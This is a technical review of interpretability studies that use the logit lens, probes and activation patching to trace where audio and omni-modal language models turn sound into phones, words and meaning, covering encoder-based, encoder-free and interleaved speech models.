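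Qwen2-Audio failed differently. For 390 of the 400 recordings, across all three languages, at least one layer produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door", which Glazer and colleagues tentatively trace to a dataset of emotional speech. They report that the model's last five encoder layers reliably gave accurate transcripts, but in their Spanish example the fifth layer from the top produced a half-English line about being sad and lonely.

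The Encoder Lens has the same main weakness as the logit lens. The decoder was trained to use only the final encoder layer, so an empty transcript from layer 15 may mean only that the format is wrong. The transcripts also mix information from the encoder with text the decoder generated on its own. Given unfamiliar input, Whisper's decoder produced no text and Qwen2-Audio's produced a memorized sentence. The results therefore show that Whisper recognizes words by around layer 31, but not how early recognition begins.

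Probes found information well before that. A probe for the speaker's gender rose from 55.5% accuracy at layer 0 to a peak of 94.6% at layer 25. When Glazer and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio the same question in words, it answered correctly 87.8% of the time. A probe for clean versus noisy recordings peaked at 90.0% accuracy at layer 27.

The result for accents is harder to use because the reported figures seem to conflict. The main text gives 97.0% at layer 22 for four accents, and Glazer and colleagues repeat that figure in the conference version, but their appendix gives 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. The two results may come from different test sets. The appendix percentages for single accents are all even numbers, which would fit 50 clips per accent but not the 337 test clips that the main text describes.

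To test whether the encoder captures meaning, Glazer and colleagues synthesised spoken words from categories such as fruits, tools and countries and trained probes to tell two categories apart. Some pairs became separable at layers 18 to 21, and average accuracy reached 85.6% in the last layer, compared with 50% by chance. This may overstate how much meaning the encoder has extracted. Countries were the easiest category, at 91.2% on average, and many country names share endings such as "-land" and "-ia". A probe could therefore separate them from tools partly by sound, which the results of Choi and colleagues make plausible.

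An intervention gives better evidence that the encoder represents more than sound. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences in which an unlikely word replaces a similar-sounding likely one, such as "white lice" where one expects "white rice". Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The researchers then replaced the activations of model components with those the same components produce for white noise. Doing this in parts of the encoder restored the spoken word in 85.0% of Whisper's errors and 68.1% of Qwen2-Audio's, so some of the bias towards the likelier word seems to arise before the decoder. However, the percentages appear to count a sentence as restored if any one of many replacements worked, which makes success easier. A fair comparison would need the rate at which the same replacements spoil correct transcripts.

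### When the decoder commits to a word

Glazer and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the decoders' text positions, using 100 utterances in each of six languages. In both models, the probability of the token that the decoder eventually chose stayed low until about layer 20, then rose steeply to an average of about 0.8 at the end. From around layer 25, the other leading candidates sounded more like the chosen token. Layers 20 and 25 are 63% and 78% of the way through Whisper's decoder.

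The saturation layer is the earliest layer whose top token matches the final output. It tended to come earlier in Whisper than in Qwen2-Audio, although Qwen2-Audio generally gave the chosen token a higher probability. A high probability alone is a poor sign here that the output is settled, because Whisper's top token had a probability of about 1 at layer 1, but that probability soon fell.

Whisper's decoder has access to the encoder's output at every layer through cross-attention. In 102 recordings that tended to make Whisper repeat itself endlessly, replacing the cross-attention output at layer 23 with that from a clean recording stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and doing the same at layer 18 stopped it in another 13%. Changing the decoder's attention among its own text positions had no measurable effect. Information from the encoder therefore still affects the decoder at about the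 depth where its choice of token settles, though the spoken word could have been recognized much earlier.

### Vectors that enter the decoder

In a model with an adapter, one can examine what arrives at the first decoder layer. Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, did this for Qwen2-Audio, for SALMONN, which also uses a Whisper encoder, and for Phi-4-Multimodal, whose encoder learned only speech recognition. For each adapter output $q$, they looked up the nearest row of the input embedding matrix $E$, the table that turns text tokens into vectors:

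$$\alpha = \arg\max_i \cos\left(q - m,\; E_i - m\right)$$

Subtracting the mean row $m$ removes what all tokens have in common. Each spoken word then goes into the first category that fits. It counts as transcribed if one of its nearest tokens is the word itself, as translated if one matches its translation, and as semantic if one is close enough to it in a multilingual set of word vectors. If none of these applies, it counts as transliterated when the tokens contain at least half of its sounds in the right order.

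The French sentence "il est mort à osaka mardi" (he died in Osaka on Tuesday) shows the first kind of result. The lookup matched "mort" to "died", a translation. It matched "mardi" to "Sunday", the wrong day but similar enough to count as semantic. It matched "est" only to "him", which fits no category. Across twelve languages, the method often matched the words it could classify in SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio to translations or related words, even in languages outside the models' audio training.

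In Phi-4-Multimodal, the nearest tokens more often spelled out the sound of the word. They were "mixtures, aris, ari" for French "mari" (husband) and "desider, tidal, ir, ial, aria, ior, io" for Italian "desiderio" (desire). In both Phi-4-Multimodal and SALMONN, over 90% of the nearest tokens were English, whatever the language of the recording. Qwen2-Audio's nearest tokens also included many Chinese ones.

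Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the encoder's training determines which pattern appears. Whisper learned to transcribe speech and translate it into English, so its output may already lean towards English meanings. This explanation is plausible but barely tested, because the evidence compares two models with only one other, Phi-4-Multimodal, which also differs from them in its language model, its training data and how much audio each position covers. A proper test would be to train two encoders that differ only in whether they learned to translate, and attach each to the same adapter and language model.

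Their other measurements complicate the answer. They trained linear probes for phones and words on both sides of the adapter. They also correlated the similarity of averaged sentence vectors with human judgements of similarity in meaning.

| Model | Phone accuracy, encoder → adapter | Word accuracy, encoder → adapter | Sentence meaning (correlation), encoder → adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 84.3% → 74.2% | 78.3% → 69.7% | 0.09 → 0.13 |
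| SALMONN | 84.3% → 69.7% | 52.9% → 38.8% | 0.47 → 0.63 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.8% → 32.4% | 12.3% → 32.3% | 0.21 → 0.54 |

By the sentence measure, the supposedly phonetic Phi-4-Multimodal passes far more meaning to the language model than the supposedly semantic Qwen2-Audio. Averaging over a whole sentence is a crude test, and Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suspect that Qwen2-Audio's short time steps lower its score. Still, the nearest tokens capture only part of what the vectors contain. The nearest-token method accounts for at most half the words in a transcript, and its rule for transliteration is lenient, since a handful of unrelated tokens will sometimes contain two of a word's four sounds in order.

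Ògúnrèmí and colleagues list Qwen2-Audio's encoder as trained along with the rest of the model, while Glazer and colleagues describe it as frozen. If it was trained further, the translations near its adapter output may come less from Whisper's original training than the hypothesis assumes.

### Why the decoder alone cannot date recognition

If "noon" first becomes readable at layer 20 of a 28-layer decoder, the encoder may have already identified the word, and the decoder only had to convert it into a format the logit lens can read. Or the encoder may have passed on speech sounds, which the decoder assembled into a word. The logit lens could give the same curve in both cases, so studying the decoder alone cannot show where the model first recognised the word.

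Evidence from Whisper suggests that Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder supplies the language model with words or something close to them. But the Qwen Team trained that encoder further, and Qwen3-Omni's encoder is not derived from Whisper. Training the same probe on every encoder layer, the adapter output and every decoder layer of one model, using the same clips throughout, could settle the question. The problem doesn't arise in models without an encoder, because all the recognition has to happen inside the decoder. Most of this evidence also concerns speech, and an encoder that identifies the spoken word "noon" may not identify a bark as the sound of a dog.

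### Nearby words at the input, unreadable first layers

Fan and colleagues see sound emerge in Qwen3-Omni only at about 12% of depth, and Selvakumar and colleagues see it much later in Qwen2.5-Omni. If a spoken "mort" enters the decoder close to "died", one might expect the logit lens to find that word earlier, in the first layer.

The nearest-token lookup used by Ògúnrèmí and colleagues compares a vector with the rows of the model's input embedding table, whereas the logit lens compares it with the output projection, which the model uses to predict the next token. The results can differ greatly, even for written text. If the input is the typed word "dog", the vector that enters the decoder is the input row for "dog", so the lookup identifies it correctly. The logit lens may still produce no sensible token at that point, as Belrose and colleagues saw in the early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

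The criteria for success also differ. The nearest-token method counts "Sunday" as a match for "Tuesday" and leaves at least half of the words unexplained, while Fan and colleagues score whether the correct option ranks first. Some spoken words can therefore be readable through the input table at depth zero but stay unreadable through the output projection for several layers. The findings would conflict only if the same table and criterion gave opposite results for the same clips in one model, and none of the three models in the adapter study is a Qwen-Omni model.

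## What happens in the layers of a model that has no audio encoder?

If a language model has no audio encoder, all the processing from waveform to meaning happens in the layers that researchers can examine. Two open omni-modal models from the summer of 2026 have this design: Gemma-4 12B, and Inkling-Small from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* gives latency and memory use as the reasons for leaving out the encoder. The design also provides a natural experiment. Qwen2.5-Omni leaves open whether its encoder or its decoder recognises the word "noon", but in a model without an encoder, researchers can see roughly how many decoder layers recognition takes.

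### What the first layer receives

In Gemma-4 12B, the first layer receives waveform samples that have gone through only one linear projection. Nothing has measured pitch or loudness at that point, and a linear probe can't do so either. To see why, take a steady tone and turn its waveform upside down. The tone sounds the same as before, but every sample has changed sign. If $W$ is the projection, $x$ the list of samples and $v$ the weights of a probe, the probe's reading changes sign too:

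$$v \cdot W(-x) = -\,v \cdot Wx$$

The two readings average to zero at every pitch, so the probe cannot predict pitch from them. The vector still contains every sample, but the model has to apply a non-linear operation, such as squaring, before pitch or energy lies along a fixed direction. The feed-forward networks in the first few layers can do this.

Inkling-Small starts one step further on, with a spectrum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes a decoder of 42 layers with 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) explains the audio input of the larger Inkling, which shares its architecture. The software cuts the sound into chunks of 100 milliseconds, measures the energy in each frequency band and rounds it to one of a fixed set of levels. Each level has a learned vector,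 and the model adds these up over the bands:

$$h_t^{0} = \sum_{b} e_{b,\,q_{t,b}}$$

Here $q_{t,b}$ is the level of band $b$ in chunk $t$. A four-second clip takes up 40 positions in this scheme, compared with 100 in Gemma. Turning the waveform upside down does not affect Inkling, because the energies stay the same.

In both models, five of every six layers attend only to a sliding window of nearby positions, and the sixth attends to the whole sequence. Inkling's layers also contain a short convolution, which mixes each hidden state with the few before it.

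### From spectrum to sentence

Harwath and colleagues analyzed the decoder layers of both models with the measurements that Pasad and colleagues had developed for speech encoders. They used PWCCA to compare each layer's hidden states with spectral features, phone and word labels, and word categories (parts of speech and broad classes of meaning). They added a comparison with sentence embeddings that a separate text model, MPNet, computed from the transcripts.

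| Similarity to | Gemma-4 12B, 48 layers | Inkling-Small, 42 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral features | peaks at layer 3 (6%) | high from the start |
| Phones | peaks at layer 8 (17%) | peaks at layer 7 (17%) |
| Words | peaks at layer 9 (19%) | peaks at layer 9 (21%) |
| Sentence meaning | grows from layer 10 (21%) | grows from layer 10 (24%) |

The similarity of Gemma's representations to the spectrum is very low at the input and reaches 0.95 at layer 3. The model has therefore learned to compute something close to the mel-spectrogram that most other systems calculate in advance. Phones, words and sentences then appear in that order, as they do in speech encoders. The two models go through this sequence at almost the same depth, although one starts from a waveform and the other from a spectrum.

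Phone and word information fall steeply after their peaks, whereas phone information stays fairly high in the self-supervised encoders that Harwath and colleagues used for comparison. Those encoders have no further task, but a language model still has to use the words, and most of its layers come after these peaks.

The peaks for parts of speech and word meaning are weak evidence that the model has extracted grammar or meaning by layer 9. Both peaks coincide with the peak for word identity, and a state that identifies the word "train" will also correlate with the labels "noun" and "artefact", because the word largely determines them. The growth in sentence similarity is harder to explain that way, because it continues while word similarity declines. It might still partly reflect the topic of an utterance, which a few key words could reveal.

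### What trained probes find

Rahul and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma alone, using TIMIT, a corpus of read American English with labels marking the start and end of every phone and word. They used only TIMIT's training split, whose 4,620 utterances gave 357,008 audio positions. They tested each probe on speakers it had not trained on, except when the task was to identify the speaker.

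The scores for pitch and energy are $R^2$ values, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For most other properties the score is macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes, so a rare phone counts as much as a common one. A dash means no figure was reported for that layer.

| Property | Score | Peak layer | Peak | Layers within 95% of peak | Layer 24 | Layer 48 |
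|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | $R^2$ | 4 | 0.93 | 3–4 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Energy | $R^2$ | 5 | 0.94 | 2–7 | – | 0.03 |
| Speaker | accuracy | 6 | 99.7% | 3–8 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Voicing | macro-F1 | 7 | 0.87 | 2–13 | – | 0.62 |
| Gender | macro-F1 | 8 | 0.998 | 1–33 | – | 0.998 |
| Dialect region | macro-F1 | 10 | 0.25 | 8–10 | – | – |
| Phone | macro-F1 | 11 | 0.65 | 8–11 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Word onset | macro-F1 | 11 | 0.76 | 8–12 | – | – |

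The pitch probe scores −0.02 at the embedding output, before any layer has run, as expected from the argument about upside-down waveforms. Four layers later, its score is nearly perfect. Voicing (whether the vocal cords are vibrating) nominally peaks three layers after pitch, but its plateau runs from layer 2 to layer 13, so the order of the two peaks means little. The energy result is also less reliable than it looks, because the software normalises the audio before the projection, which may remove some differences in loudness.

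The score for phone identity, over 57 classes, rises from 0.04 to 0.65. About 30% of the positions straddle two or more phones, meaning that no single phone fills 80% of the 40 milliseconds. Leaving these out lowers the peak from 0.649 to 0.646. Rahul and colleagues point out that this does not show that straddling positions are as informative as the others, because the others make up most of the data either way.

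When the probe had to distinguish word starts from phone changes within a word, it scored 0.85 at layer 11, against 0.43 for always giving the more common answer. The hidden states therefore contain more than the fact that the sound has changed. They may not represent the word itself, though, because English words tend to begin with certain sounds and stress patterns that a probe could learn.

By layer 24, halfway up the stack, the phone score has fallen to 0.13. This doesn't prove that the phone information is gone, because a linear probe on a single position would miss information that a later layer had put into a non-linear form. But anyone who probed only the upper half of Gemma would conclude that the model barely distinguishes speech sounds.

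### Layer 8 or layer 11 for phones?

Phone scores peak three layers apart in the two studies, although the model is nominally the same. Much of this gap is within the uncertainty of the probes, which reach at least 95% of their best phone score from layer 8 onwards. A small change in the recordings could move the peak to any layer in that range.

The remaining difference is that the similarity Harwath and colleagues measure has already begun to drop by layer 9, while the probe scores of Rahul and colleagues are still at their highest at layer 11. The studies differ in at least three ways that could explain this. Harwath and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma and Rahul and colleagues used the base version, and further training may have shifted the layers at which phones are clearest. The studies also used different recordings and phone labels.

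The measure itself is probably the main cause. If later layers add a lot of other information, such as sentence meaning, the phone directions make up a smaller part of the hidden state, so PWCCA gives them less weight and the similarity falls. A trained probe is less sensitive to this because Rahul and colleagues rescaled every coordinate first and the probe can use whichever directions help. Running both measures on both versions of Gemma with the same recordings would test this explanation.

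### Speaker, gender and dialect

A probe can identify the speaker almost without error at layer 6, but its accuracy falls to 1.6% by layer 24, where chance is 0.2%. The probe was tested on speakers from its training data, so its high accuracy at layer 6 may come partly from background noise or microphone effects, if these differed from one speaker's recordings to the next.

Gender behaves differently and stays decodable for at least two-thirds of the stack. Rahul and colleagues report the same near-perfect score of 0.998 at layer 8 and at the last layer. They also give layers 1 to 33 as the unbroken range within 95% of the peak, so the score must drop below 0.95 at layer 34. Both results can be true only if the score recovers completely by the last layer.

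The dialect probe predicted one of eight regions, and its macro-F1 peaked at 0.25. The stated baseline of 0.035 makes this look better than it is, because that baseline always predicts the largest region, which gives a very low macro-F1. Random guessing among the eight regions would score about 0.12.

Leaving out the encoder probably does not make the loss of speaker identity in Gemma's upper layers inevitable. Shi, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Hear Who Spoke What*, trained an encoder-free model to write out the speaker's identity, gender and emotion before the transcript. After fine-tuning, it correctly judged whether two recordings had the same speaker 93.2% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the same design without that training. Its accuracy on emotion rose from 64.3% to 75.7%. An encoder-free decoder can therefore carry details of the voice through to its output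 when it is trained to keep them.

### Do the early layers act as a separate encoder?

Gemma's layers have access to the prompt and any images when they process sound, unlike an ordinary audio encoder, because text and images come before the sound in its input. Harwath and colleagues tested whether the early layers nevertheless process sound as an encoder would, independently of that context.

They gave each of 1,000 audiobook recordings a neutral context of an unrelated sentence and a picture of a black-to-white gradient. Then they replaced the sentence with a request to transcribe the speech or recognise its emotion, replaced the gradient with a photograph, or did both. In Gemma, the CKA similarity between the audio states before and after the change stayed well above 0.9 until layer 12, a quarter of the way through the model, and then declined gradually until the last layer. Image states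 followed a similar curve when the caption changed.

CKA ignores column means, so the similarity would stay at exactly 1 if a request to recognise emotion added the same vector to every audio position. The result therefore shows that context hardly changes how the audio states differ from one another in the early layers, but it doesn't show whether context shifts them all together. The sliding windows may also help keep the modalities apart if the prompt or picture lies outside them.

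In a second experiment, Harwath and colleagues tested whether the model needs the modalities to interact in its early layers. They used OmniBench, a set of 1,142 multiple-choice questions that require both a picture and a recording, for example to work out what someone in the picture is talking about. For each question, they ran the text, picture and recording through the first $L$ layers separately, padding the empty places so that each input kept its position. They then joined the three sets of hidden states and let the remaining layers process them together.

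When the inputs were together from the start, Gemma answered 40.4% of questions correctly and Inkling 43.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Both stayed close to these figures when the inputs were kept apart for up to about 12 layers. Beyond that, Gemma fell to chance and Inkling to about 37%. The models can therefore answer these questions about as well without mixing the inputs in the first 12 layers. However, with 1,142 questions and an accuracy near 40%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a small loss could go unnoticed.

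Inkling's results seem to contradict each other. Its audio states hardly respond to context at any layer, apart from a small dip at layer 14 and a large drop at the last layer. Yet isolating its audio and image states from context beyond layer 12 lowers accuracy, which should not happen if those states never take in information from context.

Harwath and colleagues found a likely explanation in the boundary tokens, the markers that separate text, image and audio in the input. They compared hidden states from joint and separate processing and found that the audio, image and question positions stayed similar throughout, while the boundary tokens diverged sharply after layer 12. Inkling appears to combine the modalities mainly at those markers. This is plausible because a marker has little content of its own, so most of the information in its hidden state must arrive through attention. Swapping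 only the boundary states between runs would show whether the answers depend on them. A researcher who looks only at audio positions in Inkling could miss where the model combines audio and images.

### How good is the implicit encoder?

If the first 12 layers act as an audio encoder, their hidden states should be useful to other systems. Harwath and colleagues tested this on SUPERB, a benchmark that trains small models on frozen speech features. On tasks that need one judgement per recording, the features did about as well as those of dedicated encoders. Gemma's features scored 85.1% on speaker identification and 66.8% on emotion, compared with 81.4% and 64.9% for the 12-layer version of HuBERT.

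They did worse on tasks that require a precise account of each moment:

| Features | Phone error | Word error |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral features only | 82.0% | 23.2% |
| HuBERT, 12 layers | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-4 12B, first 12 layers | 11.1% | 9.6% |
| Inkling-Small, first 12 layers | 15.4% | 19.1% |

Coarse time steps may be part of the reason. Inkling's 100-millisecond chunks are longer than many phones, while HuBERT produces a vector every 20 milliseconds.

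Harwath and colleagues also trained smaller networks to imitate Gemma's first 12 layers on audio alone. One with 200 million parameters, about 7% of the original's size, made slightly fewer phone errors than the original, but its word error rate was 12.0%, compared with the original's 9.6%. A network the size of an ordinary audio encoder can therefore do most of what these layers do with sound, and the remaining parameters presumably serve text and images.

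A model called Mel-LLM offers a more controlled view of what an encoder contributes. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied Qwen3-Omni, describe it in *LLM can Read Spectrogram*. They built it from Phi-4-Multimodal by removing the encoder blocks and feeding in a lightly compressed spectrogram. When versions of the model were trained on the same public recordings, the average word error rate was 5.6% with the original encoder, 7.0% with an encoder that started from random weights, and 7.1% with no encoder. The encoder's advantage therefore came almost entirely from its earlier training, and the decoder could make up for the missing layers themselves.

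They then tested which decoder layers adapt to raw spectrograms. Their method trains small additions to each layer and leaves the original weights unchanged. Keeping the additions in the top 8 of the 32 layers as they were in Phi-4-Multimodal made little difference, which suggests that the adaptation happens in the first 24. This agrees with the results from Gemma, although the first 24 of 32 layers is a much looser limit than the first 12 of 48. The test also doesn't show whether the top layers process speech, only that they didn't need to change.

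How well Gemma recognises speech depends on the recording. Fan, Wang and colleagues measured word error rates of 3.8% on clean audiobook recordings and 131.5% on recordings of meetings, where Gemma often refused or replied that it detected no speech. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.) The layer-by-layer results from TIMIT also come from clean, read speech, so they may not hold for speech in a noisy room.

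### Word information is not yet a readable word

Neither study of Gemma's layers reads words directly from them. Harwath and colleagues found the peak at layer 9 by using PWCCA to search for directions that correlate with labels they supplied for the spoken words. Rahul and colleagues trained probes for phones and word onsets, but not for which word was spoken. These results show that words are decodable in this report's sense, but not that applying Gemma's output projection to layer 9 would rank "noon" near the top, as the logit lens of Fan and colleagues might in Qwen3-Omni. Sentence similarity doesn't show this either, because the comparison is with another model's embeddings, not Gemma's own representations of text.

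Gemma needs about 9 to 11 layers to get from a raw waveform to phones and words, so it would be surprising if Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which has 32 encoder layers before its decoder begins, needed another 30 to recognise speech. Selvakumar and colleagues report that words appear in the model only at 86% of depth. That could be where it converts words it recognised much earlier into the form its output projection needs. Gemma's words might also remain unreadable until near its last layer, and neither study rules that out.

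The inference is weaker for a sound such as a dog's bark than for a spoken word such as "noon". Both layer-by-layer maps use speech labelled by phone, word and speaker, whereas Selvakumar and colleagues looked for the names of sounds. No comparable map shows at which layer of Gemma or Inkling a bark becomes distinguishable from a car horn.

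## When do speech tokens become readable as the words spoken?

Sternberg and colleagues studied interleaved speech language models, which mix text and speech units. They found that the word being spoken often appears among the top text tokens in intermediate layers, although the models were not trained to transcribe speech. They call this implicit transcription. The studies of Gemma did not decode words from its layers.

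The main model is a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer text model, trained further on speech, text and interleaved sequences. Each interleaved sequence is made from a recording with a time-aligned transcript. Stretches covering 30% of the words become speech units, drawn from a set of 500, and the rest stays as text. Each word appears in only one form, so the sequence never pairs the units for "tree" with the written word. But the model can better predict the first word of text after a stretch of speech if it has identified the spoken words, which probably encourages it to represent speech and text similarly.

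For the tests, Sternberg and colleagues synthesised 282 short prompts with one correct completion each, such as "The color of grass is". They also used 2,100 natural utterances, 300 from each of seven collections. Five of these had also supplied training data, but that overlap probably doesn't explain the results, because the other two scored above average with the latent lens.

### From speech units to text and back

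For each spoken word, Sternberg and colleagues added up the logit-lens probabilities of all text tokens and, separately, of all speech units, and took the highest total at any position within the word. In the Llama model, three stages appeared:

| Layers | Depth | Tokens with most of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0–7% | speech units |
| 2–25 | 7–89% | text tokens |
| 26–28 | 93–100% | speech units |

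The text vocabulary is far larger than the set of speech units, which could favour text in the totals, but counting only the 200 most probable tokens gave the same pattern. For typed input, text tokens dominated at every layer.

The first stage may be uninformative, because a lens applied this early sometimes returns the input token, as Belrose and colleagues saw in text models. The last stage occurs because the model usually has to predict another speech unit at these positions, so its final layers have to favour speech units. The Thinker in a Qwen-Omni model outputs only text, so there is no reason to expect its final layers to return to speech units.

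The middle stage shows that the hidden states favour text, but the favoured tokens could still be the wrong words, or commas.

### How many spoken words can be recovered?

Sternberg and colleagues tested for the right words with the logit lens, the latent lens and linear probes. They trained the probes on 5 million positions of natural speech to choose among the 10,000 most frequent tokens and the words in the test. They scored the results by cumulative Recall@10, which counts a word as recovered if it ranks in the top ten at any layer and any position in its span. The fractions in the table are the shares of training tokens that came from interleaved sequences.

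| Model | Test speech | Logit lens | Latent lens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, one-third (official release) | synthesised | 61.9% | 68.1% | 87.7% |
| | natural | 71.7% | 40.3% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, two-thirds | synthesised | 49.0% | 71.9% | 81.7% |
| | natural | 57.7% | 51.7% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, one-third | synthesised | 32.9% | 58.7% | 87.1% |
| | natural | 40.8% | 43.6% | 88.0% |

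The latent lens and the probe recovered control words of similar frequency much less often. In the official Llama model, the lens recovered 14.8% of them on synthesised speech and 6.3% on natural speech, and the probe recovered 9.3% and 8.2%, respectively.

Natural speech raises the logit-lens scores but lowers the latent-lens scores. The drop probably has more to do with the method than with the recordings. The latent lens ranks the spoken word against a stored set that includes the words under test, and 2,100 natural utterances contain many more different words than 282 short prompts. With more words in the set, the spoken word is less likely to rank in the top ten. The control rate also falls by more than half, as we'd expect with a larger set.

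Probes decode the spoken word from Qwen2.5-3B about as well as from the official Llama model, but the logit lens finds only about half as many words in Qwen. The word is therefore less readable in Qwen, though about as decodable, because it is less often in a form that the model's output projection maps to that word.

Most of the signal that makes a word readable depends on the sound of the word itself. If the model were guessing the word from the preceding words, it should already be readable at the start of its span. But with the logit lens, Recall@10 in the official Llama model was only 9.2% at the first position of a word, compared with 33.9% at the last. A typical word covers six positions, but in 82% of the cases where a word was readable at a given layer, it was readable at only one or two of them.

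### What cumulative recall hides about timing

We can't use the cumulative score to find when a typical word becomes readable, because it still includes words that have dropped out of the top ten. A score of 61.9% at the last layer therefore doesn't mean that 61.9% of the words are readable there.

Sternberg and colleagues' layer-by-layer scores show the timing better. Recall rises through the intermediate layers, peaks towards the end of that range and drops sharply near the output. Text tokens dominate from about 7% of the model's depth, but the correct word is most often readable much later.

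Individual words also stay readable for far fewer layers than the text stage spans. Of the words that the logit lens recovers, only 37.7% stay in the top ten for at least five consecutive layers, and 17.3% for at least ten. These percentages may understate how long words stay readable, because only the first unbroken run of layers is counted. If a word appears briefly at layer 4 and returns from layer 12 to layer 22, only the first appearance counts.

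The two disputed figures for the depth at which sound becomes readable in Qwen-Omni are 12% and 86%. Both fall within the text stage of the Llama model, so these results don't support one figure over the other.

### "The capital of the United Kingdom is"

In one synthesised prompt, the logit lens gives "king" partway through the spoken word "kingdom" and "kingdom" at later positions. The reading changes across positions in the recording, not across layers. At the earlier position, the decoder has received only the speech units for the first part of the word, and "king" fits them well.

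Sternberg and colleagues found the same gradual build-up in recordings of single words. In the lens output, "white" first appears as "why", and "teacher" appears as "tea" and then "teach". "Pakistan" appears as "pack", later as "istan", and finally as the whole name.

"London" appears towards the end of the prompt about the United Kingdom, although the recording doesn't contain the word. The example shows only the most probable *relevant* text tokens, so it leaves out any others that ranked highly. In the official Llama model, the correct answer reached the top ten during the last spoken word in 41.6% of cases across the prompts.

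Predictions of the next word within a sentence were weaker, at 23.9% for synthesised speech and 27.1% for natural speech. Some of the misses are probably reasonable guesses. After "United", for example, "States" is as sensible a prediction as "Kingdom".

Across their prompts, Sternberg and colleagues found no consistent order between the model transcribing a word and predicting what follows. They suggest that the two may overlap.

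Another kind of speech model, which can listen and speak at the same time, also seems to predict the speaker's next words. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to one such model, PersonaPlex. When a user asked the model to explain the "pros and cons" of energy sources, its intermediate layers gave "pro" before the user said "pros", and "con" and "cons" after "and", while the model itself was silent. These are only a few examples, but a measurement over 100 conversations supports them. While the user spoke, intermediate layers gave a high probability to the user's next audio token. The final layers didn't, presumably because they had to produce the model's own output, which was mostly silence.

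The implicit transcriptions also contain errors. For the single word "lime", the Llama model first gives "lie", as expected from the first part of the sound, but then settles on "line". Sternberg and colleagues don't report how common such errors are. The 38% of words that the logit lens misses in the synthesised prompts isn't an error rate, because the model may represent many of them correctly in a form the lens can't read.

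### Which training makes the words readable?

To find out where implicit transcription comes from, Sternberg and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the same architecture and for the same number of steps. Some started from the pretrained text model and others from random weights. They used the logit lens to score each version on the synthesised prompts.

| Starting weights | Training data | Current word, Recall@10 |
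|---|---|---|
| Text model | speech, text, one-third interleaved | 48.8% |
| Text model | speech, text, two-thirds interleaved | 49.1% |
| Text model | speech, text, five-sixths interleaved | 2.7% |
| Text model | speech and text, not interleaved | 3.8% |
| Text model | speech only | 0.2% |
| Random | speech and text, not interleaved | 5.8% |
| Random | speech, text, one-third interleaved | 2.2% |

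A shared vocabulary for speech and text isn't enough to make speech tokens readable as words, because the models trained on both without interleaving should then have produced readable words too. Text pretraining alone isn't enough either, nor is interleaving without text pretraining. The logit lens is also unlikely to produce the effect by itself, because applying it to five of the seven models yields almost no readable words.

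The contrast is less clear when the cutoff is the top 30 tokens instead of the top ten. The randomly initialised model without interleaving then reaches 25.3%, compared with 61.6% for the text-pretrained model with one-third interleaving. The 25.3% may not reflect even weak transcription, because the prompts are full of common words such as "the" and "is", which a model may rank highly at any point in the sentence.

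The comparison shows that text pretraining combined with a moderate share of interleaving makes spoken words readable through the output projection. It doesn't show that the other models fail to recognise words, because Sternberg and colleagues used only the logit lens, and a probe might recover many of the words from the model trained on separate speech and text.

The drop at five-sixths is hard to explain. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that so much interleaving leaves the model with too little pure speech and pure text, but they didn't test this. Chance variation between training runs could also matter. Their one-third version scored 13 percentage points below the official release despite following the same recipe. The fall from 49% to 2.7% is much larger than that, though, and training the five-sixths version again would help show whether it was due to chance.

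### Do readable words help with facts?

Sternberg and colleagues also measured whether each model gives a higher probability to a true spoken statement, such as that a banana is yellow, than to a false version, such as that it is red. Models in which more spoken words were readable tended to do better on this test, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The correlation between test performance and how many next words were readable was 0.65.

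This doesn't show that implicit transcription helps a model retrieve facts. The reported p-value of 0.0053 corresponds to about 14 models, many of which are variants of the same base model. Text pretraining may produce both implicit transcription and factual knowledge, since it gives a model facts and a text representation that speech can align with. Sternberg and colleagues also note that randomly initialised models can have non-zero transcription scores but little factual knowledge. A causal test would change how readable the words are within one model and measure its knowledge again.

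In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) intervened on hidden states in SpiritLM, another model that uses discrete speech units. Their initial results suggest that the mechanisms for recalling facts from text carry over only partly to speech, so a readable name may not be enough for the model to find the associated fact.

### Does this happen in omni-modal models?

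No published study seems to have measured the layer at which each spoken word becomes readable in a Qwen-Omni model. The interleaved results may not carry over, because omni-modal models receive continuous vectors from an encoder instead of one of 500 units, and the encoder may already have recognised the word. Omni-modal models were also trained to transcribe speech, so readable words would be less surprising and wouldn't be implicit transcription in the sense used for the Llama model.

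The closest evidence comes from two models that process speech through an encoder but don't accept images. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen2-Audio and to Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama-3.1-8B. For 1,000 utterances, Billa took the top token at every position in each layer and measured the share of these tokens that appeared anywhere in the transcript.

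| Layer | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 0.1% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 14.9% | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.2% | 13.5% | 22.6% | 21.8% |

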